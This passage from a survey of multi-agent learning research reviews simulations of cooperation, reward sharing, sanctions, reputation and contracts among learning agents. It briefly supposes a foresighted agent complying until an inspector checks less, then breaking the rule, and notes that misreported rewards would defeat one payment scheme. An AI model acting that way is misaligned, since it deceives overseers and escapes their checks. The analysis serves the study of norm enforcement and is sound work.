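Real learning algorithms often keep some randomness in their choices permanently, which the strictness theorem does not allow. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied. The bonus depends on η, the strength of exploration. A preference for an action fades unless that action continues to yield a higher payoff. When the choice probabilities stop changing, the logarithm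 of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their long-run payoffs divided by η.

One of their games is a version of Matching Pennies, in which one agent wins if the two choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they choose different sides. The agents' choices also determine when they swap roles. Without exploration, the behaviour of agents that cared only about the current round cycled. Agents that put a weight of 0.95 on the next round behaved chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grew into large ones. With exploration at η = 0.1, agents from ten random starting points all settled on choosing each side half the time. The same strength of exploration would also end the cycles in the inspection game, where the inspector would settle on checking about 39% of the time and the agent on breaking the rule about 15% of the time.

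In Geng and colleagues' second game, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other agent 5. If either defects, the environment degrades and both get nothing until it recovers, which happens with probability 5% in each step. The agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9. With weak exploration (η = 0.5), they ended up cooperating from only about half of the possible starting points. With stronger exploration (η = 1.5), they did so from every starting point at which they sometimes tried both actions. Exploration made the agents less likely to keep defecting, and the recovering environment then made cooperation worthwhile. Even stronger exploration began to undermine cooperation because it also made the agents less likely to keep cooperating.

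But exploration does not always favour the rule. In the public goods example with charges of 0.25, the agents come to rest where

ln(x / (1 − x)) = (0.75x − 0.6) / η.

If η is above about 0.04, this equation has no solution with a high rate of contribution, and the agents end up almost never contributing, even if they began with full compliance. With charges of 0.5, once η is above about 0.22, the agents can no longer settle into universal withholding and instead contribute about 98% of the time. The outcomes differ because of the incentives agents face when the others act at random. If each of the other three contributes half the time, they charge a withholder 0.375 on average in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Withholding gains 0.6, so it is worthwhile only in the first case. An operator that relies on exploration to restore compliance therefore needs sanctions that deter violations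 even when compliance is only partial.

### Unequal learning rates

Agents that learn at different speeds can reach a different outcome from agents that all learn at the same speed. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raised its partner's by 1. Each agent could adjust its reciprocity, the chance that it cooperated after its partner had cooperated, and its forgiveness, the chance that it cooperated after its partner had defected. After playing everyone, each agent changed both probabilities in the direction that would raise its own payoff fastest, by an amount that depended on its learning rate.

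When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up defecting unconditionally. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the agents approached generous tit-for-tat. They almost always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, which gave the group nearly its highest possible payoff.

With these payoffs, an agent gains by cooperating only if its partner's reciprocity exceeds the partner's forgiveness by more than 0.5. At first most agents fall below this threshold, so all agents learn to cooperate less, and forgiveness falls almost to zero. By then, slow learners with high reciprocity have lost little of it. Other agents gain by cooperating with them, so the rest of the population learns to cooperate more. When all agents learn at the same rate, too little reciprocity survives the initial decline for cooperation to recover.

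Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. A population that had learned at different speeds still reached cooperation when they gave all its agents the same low rate, while one that had learned at a single speed still ended in defection when they gave its agents different rates. The outcome depended on the reciprocity that remained when they changed the rates.

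Generous tit-for-tat is not a strict equilibrium, because every strategy earns the same payoff against it. Disturbing even one agent can therefore upset the population. Wolfe and Plotkin moved random groups of agents away from generous tit-for-tat in populations with equal and unequal learning rates, running 500 simulations of each. Populations with unequal rates always recovered full reciprocity, and those with equal rates never did. The recovery does not contradict the strictness theorem, which concerns a different class of games and agents that stay near an equilibrium, whereas these populations moved away from theirs before returning.

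Small random errors in learning also led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, although they did not help when there were only two agents. The result varied from run to run in populations of ten, but in populations of 1,000 it was almost entirely predictable from the payoffs and the spread of learning rates. Wolfe and Plotkin proved parts of the argument, but the evidence for the path from the collapse of forgiveness to generous tit-for-tat comes from simulations. If an operator deployed many copies of one agent with the same training settings, the copies would be closer to the population that ended in defection.

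### Searching for rules that agents will keep

Selection can also help a designer choose the rules. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) built a program that monitors agents' interactions to detect situations in which they need to coordinate. It generates several candidate norms for each situation, assigns them to different agents and records how well each performs. Norms that do better than average then spread. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all agents follow it, no agent would do better by switching to another.

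The test case was a simulated road junction. A car scored 1 for moving on safely, 0.7 for stopping safely and 0 for a collision. In a worked example, half the cars never give way and half give way to cars on their right. Never giving way has a fitness of 0.25 and giving way to the right has a fitness of 0.6, so the share of cars that give way to the right rises from 50% to about 59% in one step. Over 1,000 simulations, the program took an average of 54 rounds to settle. When one of two cars had to stop, the cars ended up giving way to the right in 49% of cases and to the left in 51%. Either norm works if everyone follows it, and the one that gains an early majority spreads.

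The result depends on which norms the program offers. If neither of these norms is available, the population can settle with half the cars always giving way and the other half never doing so. The result also depends on what the agents value. When a car followed another that might stop, some simulations ended with a norm of keeping a safe distance and others with a norm of driving on. The paper's text and its table give opposite figures for which was more common. Driving on risks a collision, but a car that avoids one gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0.7.

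Giving way is easier to sustain than contributing to a common pool, because a car that ignores the usual norm is likely to crash. In the public goods example without sanctions, an agent with the norm "contribute" always earns 0.6 less than it would without the norm, so the same program would eliminate it. To keep the norm, the designer would have to offer sanctions along with it, and the agents would need a reason to carry them out.

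### What the models leave out

The strictness theorem assumes that every agent learns, but a divergent agent may never change its behaviour. With charges of 0.35, four learning agents reach full compliance if they start out contributing more than 57% of the time. The earlier calculation showed that three agents can keep contributing alongside a fourth that always withholds, but to learn to do so, the three must start out contributing more than 86% of the time.

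The learners in these models are also short-sighted. Each moves towards whatever brings a higher reward now and ignores how its behaviour will affect what the others learn. An agent with more foresight might keep contributing because it expects the others to copy a violation. It might also comply for a while so that an inspector checks less often, and then start breaking the rule.

Finally, the models give each agent a short list of actions or a few adjustable probabilities. Geng and colleagues note that complex tasks require coordinated sequences of actions, and that adding randomness to each small step may disrupt a sequence without producing a sensible alternative. A language-model agent can also change its behaviour after reading a message, without the gradual adjustment of scores that the theorems describe. Researchers have run replicator dynamics on language models, but the equations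 describe how the mix of agents changes and leave out how each agent responds to what it reads.

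## Simulations that change what agents are rewarded for

Agents in a simulated world have to discover which long sequences of movements amount to cooperating. Because researchers write the reward function, they can change how much each agent gains from the others' success while keeping everything else the same, and see whether cooperation follows.

Most of these experiments use independent reinforcement learners, meaning that each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings, although they are learning too. Each agent has its own neural network, which takes in an image of the grid around the agent and outputs a probability for each action, such as moving, turning or cleaning. After an episode of perhaps a thousand steps, each agent's algorithm makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were higher than the agent had learned to predict, and less likely if they were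 lower. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, also limits how far a single update can change the agent's behaviour.

### Sharing rewards in steps

To estimate self-interest levels, Willis and colleagues trained seven agents with PPO in two such worlds. In Commons Harvest, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Apples regrow faster when more are left in the patch, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In Clean Up, apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and cleaning it earns no reward. Neither world contains an explicit rule. Leaving the last apples or cleaning the river corresponds to contributing in the public goods example.

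The agents first learned only from their own rewards. Training started with one agent and gradually added the others. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four preserved the apple patches, but larger groups stripped them. The agent that eats an apple gets the whole benefit, while the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so the incentive to over-harvest increases with group size.

Reward sharing began only after this. At first each agent kept 77% of its reward and split the rest equally among the other six. The researchers lowered the share each agent kept in steps until it reached one seventh, so that all seven received the same reward. Each step lasted 9,000 episodes, and they ran the whole procedure five times, each with a different random seed. The table gives the average total reward around the point where cooperation appeared, along with λ, the weight each agent gives to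 another agent's reward relative to its own.

| Share kept | λ | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 |

The estimated self-interest level is the largest share at which the total was not statistically worse than the best total. It lies between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Agents therefore needed a λ of roughly 0.33 to 0.4 in Commons Harvest and 0.4 to 0.5 in Clean Up, close to the 0.5 needed in the public goods example. The difference between the two worlds is uncertain because it depends on the significance threshold. Willis and colleagues counted a total as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the Clean Up total at a share of 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more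 usual threshold of 0.05, both worlds would have had the same range.

Starting with selfish agents made this a harder test. Where a group ends up can depend on where it starts, as in the public goods example with charges, so success from a favourable start can hide a second, worse outcome. If agents that have already learned to over-harvest come to cooperate, groups with other starting points probably will too. Willis and colleagues also trained agents that had never met another agent. These learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, though more slowly. Preventing selfish habits may therefore take less sharing than breaking them, but less sharing gives less assurance that the group will not develop those habits later.

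Full sharing gave every agent the same objective, yet it did no better than partial sharing. In the runs that began with solitary agents, the best results in both worlds came at the estimated self-interest level. Willis and colleagues suggest that full sharing makes learning harder. When an agent's reward depends equally on what seven agents do, the agent can hardly tell which of its own actions helped, and it may receive a high reward while doing little. *SocialJax* (2025) describes the same difficulty. Partial sharing gave good results in two of its Harvest worlds, but a more open one, where restraint was harder, needed a fully common reward.

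In recordings from Clean Up made before the agents shared rewards, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared and returned only after pollution had stopped the apples growing. Once rewards were shared, one of the three cleaned full-time and ate nothing, and its reward came from its share of the others' apples. If each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and the other six eat equally, a full-time cleaner receives 12.5% of the total reward and each of the others 14.6%, so it gives up little by cleaning.

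### Failures of incentive and failures of learning

Agents may fail to cooperate because they would gain nothing by it or because they have not discovered what they would gain. Willis and colleagues encountered this distinction in a third world, Externality Mushrooms, which has five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all the agents, so each gets 0.4. In terms of these immediate rewards, eating green instead of red is the same as contributing in the public goods example, with one more agent. Blue mushrooms reward only the agents that did not eat them, and orange ones destroy red ones.

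The total fell slightly with reward sharing, although sharing should have helped. The explanation is that green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats a green one collects another 0.4 whenever anyone eats one of the new green ones. PPO did not learn this when all five agents trained together from the start, because the later rewards arrived many steps after the choice that produced them. Those agents ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned less than they could have. Agents that began training alone learned to eat green, since a solitary agent gets the full reward of 2, and they kept doing so as the group grew.

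Willis and colleagues checked whether a world is a social dilemma by taking agents that had already learned to be selfish or cooperative, mixing them in every proportion and measuring what each kind earned. In Commons Harvest, an agent always earned more with the selfish behaviour, so the incentives encouraged over-harvesting. In Externality Mushrooms, the cooperative behaviour generally earned more. The check can only compare behaviours that training has found, so a better selfish strategy that no agent discovered could change the result.

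Learning also failed in Commons Harvest. Even with a fully common reward, which removed any conflict of interest, seven agents together gathered fewer apples than one agent had gathered alone. All of them would have earned more if one had harvested while the other six stood in an empty corner.

Changing the algorithm but not the rewards is another way to separate failures caused by incentives from failures of learning. In the commons game studied by *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), PPO agents that had begun to over-harvest never recovered, even with prolonged training, but algorithms that learn from stored past experience behaved differently in the long run. Incentives alone cannot explain that difference. Both kinds of failure can also occur in the same group. In an environment similar to Clean Up, *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports agents that deliberately left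 the cleaning to others, and suggests that agents may also free-ride because they attribute their high rewards to harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made those rewards possible.

### Guilt and envy

An early approach gave agents a dislike of inequality instead of a share in each other's rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which an agent's objective is

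own payoff − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

They compare α to envy and β to guilt. In the public goods example, an agent that withholds alone ends up 1 ahead of each of the others, so guilt lowers its reward by β, and it gains nothing by withholding once β reaches 0.6. If one of the others also withholds, β has to reach 0.9, even without envy, and if two do, it has to reach 1.8. If all three do, no value of β is enough, because withholding then leaves everyone equal.

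Hughes and colleagues also found that the results depended on the rest of the group. They trained five agents in early versions of Clean Up and Harvest with A3C, an older algorithm. In Clean Up, all-guilty groups learned to have two members clean regularly, but guilty agents were easy to exploit, and cooperation required most of the group to be guilty. Envy did not help in Clean Up. In Harvest, even one envious agent could preserve the apples by fining agents that got ahead, although the fines used up much of what the group gained.

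Part of the benefit came from timing. The damage from over-harvesting appears long after the act, whereas the inequality penalties, which model guilt and envy, arrive almost at once. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these penalties, the improvement disappeared, even though the agents still received them. The penalties had been helping the agents learn as well as changing what they were rewarded for.

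Later experiments have been less favourable. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested the same kind of reward with PPO. In Commons Harvest, the agents either nearly stopped harvesting or fined each other, and the average total was −1,935. In Clean Up, strong guilt stopped agents from eating, because an agent that had just eaten an apple counted as ahead of a cleaner, even though apples would soon grow for the cleaner too.

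Mohamed and colleagues fixed this in Clean Up by adding each agent's expected future earnings to the comparison. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Agents rewarded when the others did well produced a higher total, 1,530 apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. The fix failed when agents could see only part of the map. They misjudged each other's prospects, and cooperation collapsed.

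Comparing rewards also undermines cooperation when agents are unequal to begin with. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) ran Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. With a different fairness reward, the low earners attacked the high earners, since this narrowed the gap. Both problems eased when the researchers measured each agent's reward against the range that agent had experienced, made some agents weigh fairness more heavily and let agents share what they knew about each other.

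### Populations with different moral rewards

Agents from different designers may pursue different ideas of good behaviour. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, mixed nine kinds of agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner 0. Selfish agents learned from these payoffs. The other eight kinds learned only from a moral reward:

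| | Prosocial version | Antisocial version |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of both players' payoffs | Minus that sum |
| Norm-following | −5 for defecting against an agent that last cooperated | +5 for doing so |
| Equality | Higher when the payoffs are closer | Higher when they are further apart |
| Kindness | +5 for cooperating | +5 for defecting |

Each population had 16 agents: eight of one kind and one each of eight other kinds. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent looked at the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round.

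Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, when most agents were utilitarian or kind. In those populations, 11 of the 16 agents (69%) had prosocial rewards, which suggests that the prosocial agents cooperated but did not get many of the others to cooperate. Selfish agents mostly defected. They cooperated most often, nearly 40% of the time, when the majority cared about equality. Even the equality-seeking agents cooperated only about 40% of the time, since mutual defection also gives both players equal payoffs.

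The norm-following agents kept their rule but made the group worse off. They learned to cooperate almost always, but when they were in the majority, the population as a whole cooperated only about 60% of the time. They tended to choose partners that defected. Their reward penalised only defection against a cooperator, and because all the agents occasionally acted at random, they risked breaking the rule by accident whenever they played with a cooperator, but not when they played with a defector. Being exploited did not lower their reward, so they had no reason to avoid it. They earned the lowest payoffs of any type of agent, while antisocial agents did especially well at their expense.

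### When no one controls every reward

In all these experiments, one researcher sets every agent's reward. Companies that deploy agents separately can't set the rewards of each other's agents, and each may prefer a selfish agent. Tennant and colleagues found that prosocial agents generally earned less in the game itself than selfish and antisocial ones. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt an added motive of this kind.

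Giving agents information about each other's rewards is easier than making them care about those rewards. The agents in Mohamed and colleagues' improved version could not see each other's rewards, so each learned to predict its own reward and used that model to estimate the others' rewards from their behavior. But the researchers still had to build in each agent's concern for the others.

Willis and colleagues reply that agents can agree to share rewards in a single binding contract before they start. In the public goods example, four selfish agents would all contribute after agreeing to keep just under 0.4 of their rewards. But agents may try to free-ride on the agreement itself. If only three agents sign and share among themselves, they still contribute, and the fourth gets 2.2 instead of 1.6. Each agent would therefore prefer to stay out while the others sign, so the contract should take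 effect only if everyone signs.

Agents can also agree to transfer reward to one another for particular actions. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract that the others could accept or veto. In Clean Up, for example, a contract could transfer reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removed. They prove that if the agents can observe the whole game and the possible contracts are varied enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. The proof assumes that agents accept any contract that would leave them no worse off. Without this assumption, as Tewolde and colleagues noted, they can all keep rejecting a good contract.

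The proposer takes the whole gain. In the public goods example, it can keep 3.4 of the total of 6.4 and leave the other three agents with 1 each, which they would have had anyway. Letting several agents make proposals does not reliably solve this, because the equilibria may then fall short of the highest total. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the payments, which may lower the total.

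Their simulations also show that a contract with the right incentives may not be enough. When they added contracts to ordinary PPO training, the agents did well in simple games but poorly in Clean Up with four or eight agents. Early in training, the agents had not yet learned how to act under each contract, so the proposer could not tell which contracts were worth offering. The researchers then had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which to propose and accept. With this change, the agents matched or outperformed a single controller trained to run all of them at once in almost every test in the more complex worlds. However, the researchers had designed the possible contracts by hand, so the agents only had to settle how much to pay, not what to pay for.

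## Simulations in which agents learn to sanction and to judge reputation

When no one controls every agent's rewards, the agents keep their own interests, and cooperation depends on how they respond to violations. Researchers have tested this by giving learning agents a beam that penalises others, a choice of partners, or ratings to pass on. Because second-order free-riding weakens enforcement, most experimenters built in a reason to sanction or comply, and how far a result applies to divergent agents depends on that reason. Most of the simulated worlds have a dozen agents or fewer, and researchers typically trained between 6 and 20 groups per condition.

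### Early work: taboos and public disapproval

Much of the later work builds on two experiments from 2020 and 2021. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to gather berries on a small grid. Eight agents from a population of 12 played at a time. Each berry gave a reward of 4, but berries of one colour were poisonous. The poison took effect after 100 steps and cut the reward from every later berry to 1. Agents could also fire a beam that lowered the target's reward by 35 and their own by 20.

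Some populations had no rule, while in others eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate a poisonous berry changed colour in the others' view, and whoever hit it with the beam received 35, for a net gain of 15. A third set of populations had the same taboo plus an arbitrary one on a harmless berry. The idea for the arbitrary taboo came from a 2019 simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which trivial rules gave agents more opportunities to see whether their group was enforcing its rules.

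Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came so long after they ate the berry that caused it. With a rule, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. Adding a second, arbitrary taboo produced more violations and more punishment at first, which gave the agents more practice. Violations later fell faster and further than with one taboo, although the agents had twice as many kinds of berry to avoid. Some populations with one taboo, but none with two, also relapsed into hitting agents indiscriminately.

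The extra taboo had a drawback, because each deserved punishment lowered the group's total by 20 and each undeserved one by 55. Groups with the arbitrary taboo earned more than those with a single taboo only in the middle of training, and the difference was statistically robust in just two of the ten periods that Köster and colleagues compared. The advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

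These agents had no selfish reason to leave enforcement to others, since firing the beam raised an agent's expected reward whenever the chance that the target had broken a taboo exceeded 20/35, or 57%. The poison rule didn't go against anyone's interest either, because the poison harmed the agent that ate it. The arbitrary taboo is a better test of compliance, because an agent that obeyed it gave up a reward of 4 to avoid a possible loss of 35. Obeying was the better choice once the chance of punishment exceeded about 11%. The agents did learn to obey, but in an environment that rewarded them for punishing violators.

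The program also decided what counted as a violation, and Köster and others kept this feature in a follow-up published in 2022. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had the agents learn what counted as a violation from each other. Every agent saw a public record of each occasion on which one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. Each used the record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. An agent received a small bonus for punishing when its classifier put the probability at 50% or more, and lost twice as much for punishing when the probability was lower. The agents therefore had to learn what a violation was, but their incentive to punish what the others punished was built in.

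In one of the two test worlds, agents could replant berries in three colours, and each colour grew faster as its share of the field rose. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half got twice as much from green, and all of them preferred eating to planting. The other world was a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grew only if the agents concentrated on cleaning one kind. An agent's colour showed what it had last planted or cleaned, and grey usually meant it was free-riding.

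Across 20 runs in the first world and 10 in the second, groups with the classifier were more likely to concentrate on one colour or one kind of pollution. They also earned more on average, even after subtracting the penalties they imposed on each other. The improvement came from whom they punished, since they punished no less than other groups. But some groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, because the classifiers had learned to label as approved whatever the agents happened to do early on.

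A weaker bonus, worth less than an apple, reduced the benefit only slightly. Earnings fell further when agents learned only from punishments they had witnessed themselves, but stayed above those of agents without the bonus. When the classifiers went on learning throughout, earnings rose early and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier may forget how to treat a violation once nobody commits it. If so, a group can lose its knowledge of a rule as well as its willingness to enforce it. In the main experiments, the researchers prevented such forgetting by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps, but the agents could then no longer learn to recognise new violations.

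### Punishment by partners and by outsiders

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) objected that berries were too plentiful in the taboo experiments for the agents' interests to conflict. They tested punishment in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with five learning agents. They ran each version 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds per run. After each round, an agent's partner could punish it (direct punishment), an agent outside the pair could (third-party punishment), or both could. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. Every agent also had a public reputation score, which rose when it cooperated or punished a defector and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator. In some versions, agents used these scores to choose their partners.

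The most important factor was whether agents gained by punishing. When an agent received a reward of 7 for punishing a defector, for a net loss of 3, the agents did not learn to punish and no population came to cooperate. The prospect of attracting better partners with a good reputation did not make up for the loss. When the reward rose to 12, for a net gain of 2, every version led to cooperation. Unlike these agents, many of Fehr and Gächter's human subjects punished at a loss to themselves.

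With the higher payment, the versions compared as follows:

| Who can punish | Cooperation at the end | Speed | Total reward at the end | Undeserved punishment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Lowest | Slowest | Highest | Almost none |
| Outsider | Higher | Faster | Lower | Some |
| Both | Highest | Fastest | Lowest | Some |

A deserved punishment lowered the population's total reward by 1 and an undeserved one by 13, so a population that cooperated more could still earn less total reward. With direct punishment, agents mostly defected for about 350 episodes and at first punished cooperators too. They had many defectors to practise on, and they learned to punish almost nobody else. With third-party punishment, cooperation spread so quickly that, as Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest, the agents may have seen too few defectors to learn to tell them from cooperators. The arbitrary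 taboo had a similar effect, in that groups with more violations early on became more accurate at punishing them.

Paying agents to punish also has a limit, because agents have fewer chances to earn by punishing as defectors become rare. With direct punishment alone, cooperation fluctuated slightly after about episode 750, in cycles like those between learning agents and an inspector. Letting agents choose their partners smoothed these cycles and raised cooperation, because agents learned to pick cooperators, who then played more games. With third-party punishment, though, partner choice slowed learning slightly.

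### Inferring rules from what others do

These networks needed a lot of experience to learn a norm from sanctions. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, instead built agents that reason about rules directly. Each agent has a list of 68 candidate rules and assumes that the others follow some common set of rules while otherwise pursuing their own interests. When another agent passes up something it would normally want, the observer uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of any rule that would explain this.

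Suppose agents would take apples from another's territory half the time if there were no rule against it, but only 5% of the time if there were. Each time a newcomer sees an agent refrain, it multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Seeing this ten times raises the probability from 5% to 97%. Seeing an agent take the apples divides the odds by ten. One divergent agent can therefore prevent newcomers from learning a rule that everyone else keeps. If three agents refrain each round and a fourth takes the apples, the odds change by a factor of 1.9³/10, or about 0.69, so the newcomer becomes steadily more confident that no rule exists.

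Oldenburg and Tan did not include such an agent. Their newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules in a world with apples, a river and private territories. Over 13 runs, it identified on average 83% of the rules within 300 steps, whereas learning from sanctions had taken millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when pollution covered more than 55% of the river, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also tended to miss a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay it, and when they failed, the newcomer took this as evidence that no such duty existed.

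To test whether rules outlast the agents that know them, the researchers ran groups of six agents, three of them experienced at the start. They replaced each agent at the end of its life with one that knew no rules. A prohibition on over-harvesting survived for three generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But the groups forgot their obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps. All six agents demonstrated the prohibition, but only cleaners demonstrated the duty to clean, so a new cleaner had just one other agent to learn from. Agents that were unsure of the rules also picked a new set to follow every ten steps, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through.

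Each agent in these experiments lost reward for breaking a rule it believed in, but nobody sanctioned violations. Oldenburg and Tan argue that motivation is less of a problem with machines, because designers can often make them want to comply. This is reasonable for an operator that builds every agent, but it leaves out agents whose learned objectives favour breaking a rule. The built-in loss of reward can also keep useless rules in place. Three agents that started with no rules converged on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

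### A regulator that learns

In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman assigned enforcement to a learning regulator. Five players each take up to 1,500 units per turn from a common resource, and what remains regrows after every round. At fixed intervals, the regulator adjusts a limit on consumption and the fine for exceeding it. Its reward is the players' total consumption, so its objective matches the group's.

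The resource grows fastest when 25,000 units remain, half of its maximum. It then gains 3,750 units per round, enough for each player to take 750. If all five took 1,500, they would exhaust the 25,000 units within five rounds, or 25 turns. Even the most active regulator in the experiment acted only every 50 turns, too slowly to respond in time, so it had to have a suitable limit in place beforehand.

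In ten runs of each version, players initially did best under this most active regulator. They consumed about 600,000 units per episode, while a steady harvest at the ideal level would yield about 750,000. But the total dropped by a third around episode 4,000, and Cheang and colleagues conjectured that the learning had become unstable. Consumption did not stabilise at the level achieved under more active regulators when the regulator acted every 200 turns, and it never reached that level when the regulator acted every 500 turns. A less active regulator has less time to react and gets less practice.

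Consumption was higher when the researchers fixed the fine multiplier at 2 or 3 than at 0.5 or 1. If the fine is the excess consumption times this multiplier, a violator keeps half of the excess at 0.5 and breaks even at 1, so neither would deter a selfish player. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable gain. All five players used the same network, so none could have a different objective from the rest. The experiment therefore tests whether a regulator can find a workable limit for similar players, and one player that persistently broke the limit might be much harder to regulate.

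### Reputation without a fixed scoring rule

In separate tests, Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents did not learn to cooperate when they could use only reputations and their own past experience. The program calculated those reputations, and every agent saw the same accurate scores. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that learn both to rate each other and to act on the ratings.

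Ten agents play in random pairs, and each keeps a rating from −1 to 1 for every other agent. Before a game, an agent combines its ratings with those of its neighbours in a social network. After the game, it revises its rating of its partner based on their last two encounters. The parts of each agent that assign ratings learn from the same reward as the part that chooses actions, so the agents come to rate each other in whatever way helps them earn more. Song and colleagues did not tell the agents that cooperators deserve high ratings, but they did add a term to the training that pulls each agent's ratings towards the average of its neighbours'.

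In the main game, an agent that helps its partner loses 0.3 and the partner gains 0.5. In one test, the researchers placed a single learning agent among nine agents that defected against any partner rated 0.5 or below. The nine raised a partner's rating by 0.25 each time it cooperated with them, so even without gossip, a newcomer could rise from 0 to 0.75 by cooperating three times. The learner cooperated often enough to pass the threshold, and the others began to cooperate with it. When it had many connections, its good opinion of the others also spread through the network, and they started cooperating with each other.

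The learner did this out of self-interest. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with the two agents that always cooperated. Song and colleagues explain that it did not exploit them fully because agents that cared about its reputation would have found out.

When all ten agents learned together, they cooperated more than ordinary PPO agents, which ended up defecting. Cooperation was highest in networks where a few agents had many connections. In a more complex grid game, the improvement was only moderate. Removing gossip lowered cooperation considerably, and cooperation never emerged when agents could not use their own experience to assign ratings.

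Under the norm that emerged in fully connected groups, agents tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. Standard reputation norms generally do the opposite, and this one seems unlikely to deter a persistent defector. Each experiment had six runs, and none included an agent that defected regardless of its partner's reputation. Agents of this type end cooperation in Sugaya and Wolitzky's large populations. Agents also passed on their ratings automatically, so none could lie about another.

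### Incentives when the payoffs change

Fixed payments between agents, like fixed penalties, can stop working when the stakes rise. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. In an earlier method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least 1 to secure cooperation in this game, or 10 if every payoff is ten times larger. Another method, in which agents learn how much to pay each other, produced cooperation with the original payoffs but failed when the researchers rescaled them.

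Altmann and colleagues' agents instead calculate payments from their current rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and a neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

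Suppose agent A keeps defecting while agent B cooperates, and only A reports. A reports 0, and B replies with its average, −3. A's reward becomes −3 and B's becomes 0. A would have received −1 by cooperating, so A no longer gains by defecting. If A defects just once after a long period of cooperation, B's average is still close to −1. A then receives about −1, the same as if it had cooperated, so an isolated mistake does not lead to a heavy penalty.

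The payments are differences between rewards, so they grow and shrink with the payoffs. Altmann and colleagues prove that their method favours cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, and that this remains true if all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. They also report that cooperation persisted under changing rewards in more complex worlds, unlike with earlier methods. They caution that agents may not learn to cooperate even with the right incentives. The proof also assumes that the change affects every agent equally. If only one agent's rewards grew, the others' replies could penalise it even though it had done nothing wrong.

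The method also relies on honest reports. In the example, if A reported −3 instead of 0, B would reply with 0 and A would keep its whole gain from defecting. A would also keep the gain if it sent no report. The simulated agents took part because the researchers had programmed them to.

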